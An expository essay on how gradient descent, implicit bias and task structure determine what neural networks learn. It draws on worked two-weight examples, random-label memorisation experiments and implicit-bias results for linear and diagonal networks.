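# How loss minimisation and the structure of a task determine what a neural network learns

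## Training as the search for a low point of an error function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a probability for each thing the photograph might show. Engineers start the weights at small random values, then run a training procedure that changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error on a set of examples. Much the same procedure produces networks that sort photographs, play board games and write text. One old explanation of its success is that the loss can fall only if the network exploits regularities in the task. If so, one could learn a good deal about a trained network by studying only the task. How far this explanation holds depends on which loss one means and on how many different networks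 would reach the same loss.

### One step of gradient descent

A network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Units between the network's input and output are called hidden units. The training examples give the right output but do not specify what a hidden unit should compute.

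The smallest useful example has a single unit, no nonlinear function, two inputs and two weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose there is one training example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 5, and let the loss be the squared error:

L = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

If both weights start at zero, the output is 0 and the loss is 25. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The slopes are −10 for w₁ and −20 for w₂, so raising either weight lowers the loss. A step of gradient descent subtracts from each weight its slope times a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights move to (0.5, 1), the output rises to 2.5 and the loss drops to 6.25. The next step moves the weights to (0.75, 1.5) and lowers the loss to about 1.56. Each step halves the remaining error, and the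 weights approach (1, 2), where the loss is zero.

Large networks follow the same rule, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate and ∇L the gradient. Back-propagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers, which takes roughly as much computation as producing the output. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a random batch of examples instead of the whole set. Networks that output probabilities usually train on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. The loss is 1 bit when that probability is one half and about 0.014 bits when it is 0.99.

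### The loss as a surface

The loss for two weights can be plotted as a surface, with the weights as the two directions of a map and the loss as the height above each point. In the example above, the surface is a long trough whose floor is the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and gradient descent from the origin runs straight down one wall. *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation* (Plaut and Hinton, 1987) describes the general case as a space with one dimension for each weight and a height dimension for the error. Nobody can visualise this space for thousands of weights, but gradient descent needs only the local slope.

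This picture belongs to connectionism, a research programme of the 1980s that modelled thought with networks of neuron-like units. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented learning as steepest descent on a surface in weight space. They noted that for linear units with no hidden layer and squared error, the surface is shaped like a bowl, so small enough steps must lead to the best weights. (With too few examples, the bowl becomes a trough, as described above.) Hidden units remove this guarantee because the surface can then have local minima, which are points above the lowest level from which every small step leads upwards. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had no proof that descent would avoid these minima, but in their simulations this "apparently fatal problem" did not matter for a wide variety of tasks.

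Philosophers met these ideas largely through Paul Churchland. *Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso and Cottrell, 2012) calls him connectionism's ambassador to philosophy. *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth, 2019) reproduces a diagram adapted from a 1987 work of his. It plots a network's error as height over the strengths of two synapses, and a path winds down from a random starting position to a point labelled "global error minimum". For n synapses, the full space has n + 1 dimensions. An important difference from the trough is that the drawing has only one lowest point, not a whole line of them.

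Churchland also held that training gives a network a map, in many dimensions, of the similarities and differences among the things it has to tell apart. Matthew Brown, who wrote his dissertation under Churchland, summarises this theory in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). A network that learns to sort faces into male and female acquires a space of possible faces, with typical faces of each sex in separate regions and ambiguous ones near the border. Brown specifies that the training faces must be a representative sample and that the distinction must be a real dimension of difference among faces. If both conditions hold, the map gets its structure from the task.

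### Formal structure

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain", and that the interactions of these units capture the regularities in the task. Formal structure is a more precise notion than "regularities". It means relations among inputs and outputs that one can state without saying what the data are about.

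Mirror symmetry is an example, where the correct answer depends only on whether a list of digits reads the same backwards. Linearity is another. A function f is linear if f(ax + bx′) = a·f(x) + b·f(x′), so mixing two inputs mixes their outputs in the same proportions. Composition builds one relation by chaining others. In a simple family tree, a person's mother is their father's wife, so "mother" is "father" followed by "wife", and this holds for any family of that shape.

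The 1986 paper describes a network with six binary inputs and two hidden units that learned to detect mirror symmetry. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible inputs, the weights at mirrored positions had equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetric input sent a total of zero to both hidden units. On each side of the middle, the sizes of the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4. This gives each of the eight possible half-patterns a different sum, which only its mirror image can cancel. The rule is visible in the weights, but the demonstration did not test generalisation, which is good performance on examples not used in training, because training used all 64 inputs.

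Kinship gave a better test, using two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, written as triples of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network trained on 100 of the 104 triples and then got the other four right. One hidden unit separated English from Italian people. Most of the others did not depend on nationality, so an English person had nearly the same internal code as the Italian in the same position. This is a clear case for the connectionist view, though four triples make a very small test. Besides reducing the loss, the training procedure shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each change. This technique, called weight decay, removes weights that do nothing to reduce the error.

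### Training loss and population loss

Training loss is the average loss over the examples used in training. Population loss is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. Gradient descent can use only the training loss, although users care about the population loss.

Plaut and Hinton encountered the gap between training loss and population loss in 1987. They trained a network to decide whether a tone rose at the beginning, given a noisy picture of the sound with six frequency bands and nine time steps. The network had 54 inputs, 24 hidden units, two outputs and 1,344 connections. They first trained it on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. It learned to classify the difficult ones using accidental patterns in their noise, so it did badly on new examples. Plaut and Hinton's explanation was that a network without a strong prior model of the task cannot distinguish an accident of a small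 sample from a systematic relation. They then generated a new example for every step, so that each step followed, on average, the slope of the population loss. After 250,000 examples, the network was right 97.8 percent of the time.

The claim that loss falls only through regularities therefore needs to be split into two claims. One is that population loss can fall only if the network exploits a dependence between input and output. The other is that the same holds for training loss.

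For log loss, a short calculation supports the population version. Let X be the input and Y the correct answer, with true probabilities p. Take first a predictor that ignores the input and always gives the same probabilities q(y). Its expected loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(Y) + D(p‖q)

Here H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) is the entropy of the answer, which measures how uncertain the answer is before the input is seen. The other term, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So the best predictor that ignores the input outputs the base rates, and its average loss is H(Y).

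Now let the predictor use the input. The same step applies separately at each x, and averaging over inputs gives an expected loss of H(Y|X) plus an average divergence, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the input is known. No predictor scores below H(Y|X). The largest possible gain from looking at the input is therefore

H(Y) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y)

which is the mutual information between input and output. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Suppose the answer is a fair coin toss and the input is a report of the toss that is wrong one time in ten. Then H(Y) is 1 bit, H(Y|X) is about 0.47 bits, and no network of any size can gain more than 0.53 bits. The tone task has a floor of the same kind. Noise can make a rising tone and a level one produce the same picture, and Plaut and Hinton pointed out that no system could be right every time.

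An untrained network can easily have a loss above H(Y), for instance if it gives wrong answers high probability. It can then reduce its loss to H(Y) by learning only how common each answer is, but it must use the input to get below H(Y).

Dependence is also much weaker than formal structure. Suppose the 64 lists of six binary digits are equally likely, and each is labelled by the rule "the first digit is 1". The mutual information between list and label is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the labels come from a fixed table that assigns 32 ones and 32 zeros to the lists at random, although the only way to state that relation may be to recite the table. The bound limits how much a network can gain from the input. It does not determine whether the gain comes from a rule or a stored table, or how the network behaves on inputs that the source never produces.

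The calculation still holds for training loss, but it rules out almost nothing. If the training set is treated as the whole population and no input occurs twice, each input determines its answer, even when the answers came from coin tosses. A network that stored every answer would count as exploiting this dependence. Experiments on photographs with random labels directly test whether gradient descent can lower the training loss when there is nothing else to exploit.

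### Many solutions for the same data

Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation, and usually more than one setting of the weights achieves it. In the two-weight example, gradient descent ended at (1, 2), but the weights (3, 1), (5, 0) and (−1, 3) also give exactly 5 on the training input. On the new input (1, 0), the four settings give 1, 3, 5 and −1. Since all four fit the training example equally well, something other than the data must determine which one training reaches.

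The no-free-lunch theorems show, in a specific sense, that no way of choosing is best for every task. Suppose the task is to assign yes or no to each of the eight lists of three binary digits, and the training set covers six of them. The two unseen lists have four possible pairs of answers. Whichever pair a learner predicts, it gets both answers right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the other. If all four cases are equally likely, every learner gets half the answers right on average. David Wolpert proved general results of this kind in his 1996 paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. They apply even to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and keeping whichever method predicts it best. Loosely speaking, the opposite policy, keeping the method that predicts worst, does better than cross-validation on as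 many possible targets as it does worse.

The theorems concern error outside the training set, and they hold for loss functions such as a plain count of mistakes. Under squared error, guesses near the middle of the range do better on average simply because they are never very far from the correct value. Wolpert returned to the subject in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where he also discusses "free lunch" theorems that others have derived. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, dispute the sceptical conclusion that all learning algorithms equally lack justification. They argue that the theorems presuppose purely data-driven algorithms, whereas many standard algorithms are model-dependent and also need a model of the task. That seems right as a description of practice, but these algorithms still rely on an assumption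 about the task, which is now in the model rather than the algorithm.

Real tasks are nothing like a uniform draw from all possible functions, so the theorems do not rule out learning in practice. They do imply that the structure of a task cannot fully explain why a network generalises, because another learner could fit the same examples and fail on the same task. The task's structure has to match a bias that the learner already has.

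In the two-weight example, the preference comes from gradient descent. Every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights can move only along that direction. If they start at (4, 0) instead of the origin, they end at (4.2, 0.4), which also fits perfectly but gives 4.2 on the new input, where the earlier solution gave 1. The loss has no term that favours either solution. A training procedure's preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well is called implicit bias. Weight decay is an explicit bias, because someone has deliberately added a pull towards small weights.

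### What a network can express, can find and does find

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule, which includes the starting weights. It also describes how theorists have shifted their attention over the decades from which functions a model can represent, to when learning from a finite sample generalises, to how training proceeds. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

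What a network can express depends on its architecture alone. The classic example is exclusive-or, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is on. Rumelhart and colleagues explain that a network without hidden units cannot compute it because the inputs that overlap least, 00 and 11, need the same answer. Adding one hidden unit is enough. It turns on only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit, which cancels the inputs' joint contribution. Larger networks can express nearly anything of practical interest. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) cites the result that a network of size on the order of T² can capture any function that takes a computer on the order of T steps to evaluate. Expressive power therefore explains little about what a network learns, because the same network could also have expressed many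 bad solutions.

Training may not find every function that a network can represent. Finding the weights with the lowest training error is NP-hard even with three hidden units, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Neyshabur and colleagues report that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are targets that a small network can represent exactly but on which probably no efficient algorithm, whatever form its predictions take, can guarantee better than chance. These results concern worst cases, but gradient descent also has limits of its own. It can fail on a rule as simple as parity, which is whether the number of ones in a list is odd.

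An experiment in the 2014 paper bears on which solution training finds when many are within reach. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and varied the number of hidden units. On MNIST, 32 units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The error on new examples kept falling as the networks grew, although textbook theory at the time predicted that further units would only add room for overfitting, a good fit to the training examples with poor results on new ones. The error fell with size even when the researchers replaced 5 percent of the labels in a smaller training set with random ones. They used no weight decay or other penalty in the main runs. A different optimiser that worked on all the examples at once gave almost identical results, so the randomness of the batches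 was not the cause.

They explained this by an implicit bias towards solutions of low complexity. They suspected that the relevant complexity was the overall size of the weights rather than their number, but admitted that they did not know. They also wrote that for large networks the vast majority of the weight settings with the lowest training error would generalise terribly, so the optimiser must be avoiding them. They did not measure this, but one can test it, at least for small networks, by drawing weights at random until some fit the data.

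## Photographs with random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether the training loss of standard image classifiers can still fall when no rule links inputs to answers. They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten equally common classes such as ships and horses, and gave each one a random label from the ten, which it kept throughout training. They used the same architectures, optimiser and learning-rate schedule as for true labels, but switched off weight decay and other regularisation.

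Training worked anyway. In the table below, blind guessing would score 10 percent on test photographs.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
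| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. In the other two networks, each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Without retuning, the network reached 95.2 percent accuracy on randomly labelled training photographs but only 0.11 percent on test photographs, close to the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. Random labels took longer to fit than true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise. They began fitting these sooner than randomly labelled photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs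 of the same kind of object do.

A random label is independent of its photograph, so by the mutual-information bound no network can have an expected log loss below ln 10, about 2.30, on new photographs with random labels. The training loss has no such lower bound, and on CIFAR-10 it went to zero. The population loss rises if the network becomes confident about new photographs. If it assigns probability 0.99 to one class and divides the remainder equally among the other nine, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 6.80, or about 6.1.

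Training loss can therefore fall even when a network exploits no regularity, unless the fact that each training photograph has a label counts as one.

### Room for every label

Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. Their construction projects the examples onto a line, in a direction chosen so that each lands at a different point. Each example gets its own hidden unit, with a threshold just before that example's point. A unit outputs zero below its threshold and a growing number above it, so the first example activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. The first unit's output weight can therefore be set to get the first label right, then the second unit's to get the second label right without changing the first, and so on through the remaining examples. The direction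 uses d weights, and the thresholds and output weights use n each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, 103,072 weights would be enough, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

This proves only that such a solution exists. The experiment adds that gradient descent easily finds some solution that fits.

The result was a problem for learning theory, which had tried to explain good generalisation by limits on what a network can fit. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, is essentially how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so it gives no useful guarantee of generalisation, even though the same small Inception network classifies 86 percent of new photographs correctly after training on true labels. Regularisation did not always prevent networks from fitting random labels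 either. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the large Inception network still fitted 91 percent of the random ImageNet labels, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels once weight decay was on. Researchers still disagree about why networks that can fit random labels generalise from true ones.

### Shared patterns before noise

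A network that can memorise all its training data may still not do so when the labels are true. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for a difference early in training. They trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 starting points, then counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples right. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise instead of images, the counts varied about as much as they would if all examples were equally hard. The counts varied more for real images with random labels, which suggests that the networks made some use of shared patterns even when the labels were random.

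They also randomised between 20 and 80 percent of the labels and left the others true. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as it fitted the random labels. During that decline, Arpit and colleagues could change the predicted class of a growing share of images by altering them imperceptibly, which they took as a sign that the network's function was becoming more complicated. Zhang and colleagues had already found that networks trained on such mixtures end up fitting every label, true or false, and that their final test error rises steadily with the share of false labels.

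*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) uses gradients to explain why networks learn patterns first. Photographs that look alike and have the same label change a weight in similar ways, so their contributions to a training step add up. If similar photographs have unrelated labels, their contributions partly cancel. In Gu and Tresp's runs with random labels, gradients were small and accuracy barely changed at first, then the network fitted the labels quickly. There was no such delay with true labels. They measured the gradient with respect to the pixels as a stand-in for the gradient with respect to the weights, so the cancellation is an inference from their data. The inference is plausible, and the explanation does not require the loss to include any reward for generality.

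### Structure in the images alone

Randomising the labels leaves the photographs unchanged. Neighbouring points still tend to have similar brightness, and the weights can come to reflect such regularities whatever the labels are. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens in the first layer under idealised conditions, in which the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero and the starting weights favour no direction. After training on random labels, the principal components of the first-layer weights lie along the same directions as those of the inputs. The first principal component of a set of inputs is the direction in which they vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it.

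The proof uses symmetry. In a simple example, each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently and by different amounts. Reversing the sign of x₁ in every example produces a data set that was just as likely to occur. The random labels are equally likely with either data set, and the starting value of w₁, the weight on x₁, was just as likely to have the opposite sign. Every training run therefore has an equally probable mirror image that ends with −w₁ in place of w₁. The average of w₁w₂ over runs must then equal the average of −w₁w₂, so both averages are zero and the two weights are uncorrelated, as the two coordinates are.

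The argument works for any learning rate and any later layers. It generally fails with true labels, because reversing x₁ would change which inputs go with which label. Maennel and colleagues still observed the alignment on CIFAR-10 with true labels. They suggest that the patch a first-layer filter covers, only three by three pixels, is nearly independent of the photograph's class.

This inherited structure can speed up later learning. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a 2014 convolutional network, on 20,000 randomly labelled photographs and then on 25,000 different ones. The second stage went faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were true or random. The first stage had also enlarged the weights, which can itself speed up later steps, but the advantage remained when they shrank the weights back to their original overall size. In a smaller network, they replaced the trained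 filters with random ones that had the same variances and correlations, and the gain was the same to within measurement error. They could also compute suitable filters from the images without any training on labels. Using such filters in all three convolutional layers of one network raised its test accuracy from 31 to 40 percent after 100 steps, and from 53 to 56 percent after 1,000 steps.

The transfer can also be harmful. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the first stage slowed learning in the second. Many units in the later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding when the data changed, though this effect was weaker in wider networks. When the second stage used true labels, VGG16 reached a lower final test accuracy than when trained from scratch, even where it learned faster.

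A memorising network thus learns how parts of images relate to one another, which is real structure in its data. But this structure cannot help it predict the random label of a new photograph.

### Twenty networks with the same random labels

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, asked what memorising networks do with images they have never seen. They trained 20 convolutional networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with one fixed set of random labels. The networks differed only in their starting weights. They trained 20 more on the true labels, and another 20 on images made of random pixels. For each image, they measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence

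JSD = H(p̄) − (1/20) Σ H(pₘ)

Here pₘ is the list of class probabilities from network m, p̄ is the average of the 20 lists, and H is entropy. The divergence is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities. It is largest when each network gives one class a probability of 1 and the networks are split evenly among the classes.

With true labels, disagreement between the networks stayed low on both training images and new ones. With random labels, the networks disagreed increasingly on the training images for a while, then agreed almost perfectly because they had all fitted the same labels. On new photographs, they grew more confident but disagreed more. Networks with different starting weights spread their predictions for a given new photograph evenly over the ten classes.

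This is evidence against the simple view that a memorising network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If all the networks measured similarity the same way, they would also agree on new images. The view could still hold if each network had its own measure of similarity, fixed by its starting weights. The networks trained on random pixels disagreed about as much as 20 equally confident networks choosing independently would. Those trained on randomly labelled photographs disagreed somewhat less, so real images may leave them with a little in common. Attri and Guth present this comparison as descriptive rather than as a statistical test.

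Gu and Tresp reported a similar contrast in 2019, using three architectures, and described it as "one way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". The effect also appears inside networks. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), describes an earlier comparison in which the early layers were about equally similar across all networks, but the deep layers of generalising networks resembled each other substantially more than those of memorising networks did.

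A layer's weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. A component's strength is its singular value. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) divides these strengths by their total and takes the entropy of the result. This entropy, called effective rank, is low when a few components dominate. It was high for networks trained on random labels and much lower for those trained on true labels. The strongest directions of neighbouring layers aligned with each other only when the labels were true. A rule covering thousands of images plausibly needs fewer directions than a list of unrelated answers. However, low rank alone does not establish that a network has found a rule, since Yunis also found that weight decay lowers the rank.

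### Repetitions per photograph

If a network stored each label separately, the number of times it had to see a photograph would not depend on how many others were in the set. Attri and Guth tested this with sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images. They counted the passes needed to reach 95 percent training accuracy, where each pass presents every image once. With a constant batch size of 108, the counts were close to

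t = a + b/n

where n is the number of images. The constant b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, but a differed. The last two columns of the table apply the formula with b set to 75,000.

| Condition | Limit for very large sets (a) | 3,125 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | about 34 | about 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | about 59 | about 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | about 53 | about 31 |

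Adding more photographs reduced the repetitions needed even with random labels, where the other photographs contain no information about the right answer. A decrease is unsurprising with true labels, because each photograph of a ship helps the network learn the others.

Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of presentations, an + b, which is a constant number per image plus a fixed 75,000 or so. A larger set spreads these fixed presentations over more images, so the number per image falls. At 108 images per batch, they amount to roughly 700 weight updates. What the 700 updates accomplish is unknown, but they cannot only be teaching the network about natural photographs, because images of random pixels require the same number.

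Attri and Guth ran each configuration once and present the curve as a summary of their measurements, not a law. When they increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the size of the training set, the decrease persisted for random labels. For random pixels it disappeared at the larger sizes, and the networks did not completely memorise the three largest sets within 100 passes. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend, that networks needed more passes to fit noise as the set grew. They used fully connected networks and counted passes until accuracy reached 100 percent, and either difference could contribute to the different result. A network near the limit of what it can store may also need more passes for each added example, even if the fixed part of training takes fewer passes.

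### Storage limits and what follows from them

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured such a limit in bits. They used small GPT-type language models, which assign probabilities to the next token (piece of text) given the tokens before it. To rule out generalisation, they trained the models on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen uniformly at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore contains 11 bits of information, and each string contains 704. Encoding a string using the probabilities from a model that has stored nothing about it takes at least 704 bits on average. If the model has memorised the string, it assigns the string a probability near 1, and the encoding takes almost no bits. The amount memorised is the total number of bits saved across all the strings.

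Models with enough capacity memorised small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, for models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights. One model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete strings' worth. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best way to use the weights.

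Once a model is full, further random strings cannot raise the total, so it stores less about each string on average. Real text differs because many passages share regularities. For real text, Morris and colleagues counted as "unintended" memorisation only what a model stored about particular passages beyond what a reference model, trained on far more text, could predict. As the training set grew, this quantity rose until the models were full, then fell. The loss on new text rose just before that point and then began to fall, a pattern called double descent. One theory they offer is that a model without room to store passages individually has to share information between them. They call the change "grokking", a word that more often means a delayed switch from memorised answers to a rule within a single training run.

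Limited storage capacity cannot be the general reason why networks learn rules. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂ 10), or about 0.1 bit for each weight in the small Inception network. If that network could store anything like 3.6 bits per weight, it could have stored the labels about 35 times over. The 3.6-bit figure comes from a different architecture and task, but the margin is wide. When trained on the true labels, the network still learned patterns that held for most new photographs.

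These experiments do not contradict the claim about population loss. For training loss, the evidence supports only a weaker claim. When the training set contains both patterns shared across photographs and isolated labels that must be memorised, gradient descent tends to fit the patterns first, even if the network has enough capacity to memorise every label. The patterns come from the task, and the tendency to fit them first is an implicit bias of the network and its training procedure.

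## Linear models with more weights than examples

The evidence that gradient descent favours some solutions over others in image classifiers is experimental, but in a linear model we can prove which solution it reaches. A linear model is a single unit without a nonlinear function, with output w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. If there are more weights than examples, and no training input is a weighted sum of the others, then infinitely many settings of the weights fit every example exactly, whatever the labels are. The model can therefore memorise random labels, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues could.

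### Descent from zero and the smallest solution

With squared error, the loss is Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² and its gradient is 2Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds some multiple of each training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all weighted sums of those inputs.

The span contains only one exact fit. Call it w*, and let w be any other exact fit. The two give the same output on every training input, so (w − w*)·xᵢ = 0 for each i. The difference w − w* is thus at right angles to every training input, and also to w*, which is a sum of them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

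‖w‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖w − w*‖²

where ‖w‖, the Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Every other exact fit is therefore longer than w*. With small enough steps the loss goes to zero, so gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, although nothing in the loss rewards small weights. From any other starting point, the same argument shows that it reaches the exact fit closest to that point.

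The earlier two-weight example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, shows both cases. Descent from (0, 0) ended at (1, 2), the smallest solution. From (3, 0), the output is already 3, so descent adds only 0.4 times (1, 2) and stops at (3.4, 0.8). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that momentum (letting earlier steps carry over into later ones) and random batches do not change the solution. Steps of either kind still add only multiples of the training inputs.

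The proof also shows that training cannot change the output on the input (2, −1), because that input is at right angles to (1, 2). The output stays at 0 when training starts from the weights (0, 0), and at 6 when it starts from (3, 0). With n independent examples and d weights, training leaves the starting weights unchanged in d − n independent directions.

### Start, update rule and parameterisation

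Other update rules reach different solutions of the same equation. Sign descent ignores the size of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Starting from zero, both weights rise together until their shared value w satisfies 3w = 5, and with shrinking steps they settle at (5/3, 5/3). The largest weight in this solution is smaller than the largest weight in any other. This is guaranteed here because there is only one example. With several examples, the signs of the slopes can change during training, so the guarantee no longer holds.

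One can also keep plain gradient descent and write the model differently. Let w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and train u₁ and u₂. The model can still express every non-negative solution. But the slope of the loss with respect to u₁ now contains a factor u₁, so a weight close to zero moves slowly and a larger one moves faster. For very small steps, each w grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its input. If both weights start at a small value ε, then at any later time

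w₁ = εe^S and w₂ = εe^(2S)

where S depends on how long training has run. The second weight pulls far ahead before the first has grown noticeably. With ε = 0.0001, training ends near (0.016, 2.492). As ε shrinks, the end point approaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

| Procedure | Solution | Euclidean norm | Largest entry | Sum of absolute values | Output on (1, 0) |
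|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.49 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Squared weights, both starting at 0.0001 | (0.016, 2.492) | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.51 | 0.016 |

The example and the final loss are the same in every row. The predictions on (1, 0) differ because of the starting point, the update rule or the parameterisation (how the weights enter the model). The correct prediction depends on the task. If the second input number alone determines the answer, the squared model predicts almost exactly the right value, but plain descent from zero does not.

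Mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, explains several of these results. It uses a convex function Ψ of the weights, called the potential, and applies each gradient step to the slopes of Ψ instead of to the weights. If training starts at the minimum of Ψ, these slopes remain a weighted sum of training inputs, so any exact fit that training reaches has the smallest Ψ of all exact fits. When Ψ is half the squared Euclidean norm, mirror descent is ordinary gradient descent. The squared model trained with tiny steps corresponds to a potential whose slopes are the logarithms of the weights.

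The choice of potential also matters outside linear models. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) describes earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million weights. A potential based on tenth powers of the weights gave better test accuracy than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. One based on absolute values drove many weights towards zero and did worse, so a bias towards few non-zero weights does not help on every task.

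### Diagonal linear networks

The squared model is the simplest diagonal linear network, a network without nonlinear units in which each input number passes through its own chain of weights. A weight u at zero receives no gradient, and u² can never be negative. To allow negative weights, researchers write each weight as u² − v² and start u and v at the same value α, which makes the model's initial output zero for every α.

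Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, set out the known result for infinitely small steps. Training reaches the exact fit that minimises Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(z² + 4) + z sinh⁻¹(z/2)

For small z, q is close to z²/4, so a large α leads to the smallest Euclidean norm. For large z, q is close to |z|(ln|z| − 1). When α is tiny, the logarithm varies little from one weight to another, so training leads to nearly the smallest sum of absolute values. In the running example, the weights are about (0.016, 2.49) for α² = 0.0001, (0.46, 2.27) for α² = 0.1 and (0.92, 2.04) for α² = 1. They approach (1, 2) as α² increases further.

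Training from a large start is called lazy, because u and v change by only a small fraction of their starting size. Training from a small start is called rich. Here the relative sizes of the internal weights change completely, and the solution has few large entries. (Products of full matrices instead of single numbers lead towards low rank.)

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend the result to finite steps, random batches and any number of layers. Finite steps have the same effect as changing the starting point. That change depends on the whole path of training, but it vanishes as the steps shrink. For deep diagonal networks, the theorems about infinitely small steps therefore approximately describe actual gradient descent when the learning rate is modest.

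### Classification and the maximum margin

Classification with logistic loss differs from regression because no finite weights reach zero loss. For a label y of 1 or −1, the logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). The data are linearly separable if some w makes the score y w·x positive for every example, which is always possible with more weights than examples and linearly independent inputs. Doubling such a w raises every score and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. The predicted class is the sign of w·x, so it depends on the direction in which the weights grow and not on their size.

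Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction is the maximum-margin separator. The margin is the distance from the boundary w·x = 0 to the nearest training example. Their theorem states that, for small enough steps and any starting point,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where t is the number of steps and ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. The remainder ρ stays bounded for almost all data sets and never grows faster than log log t.

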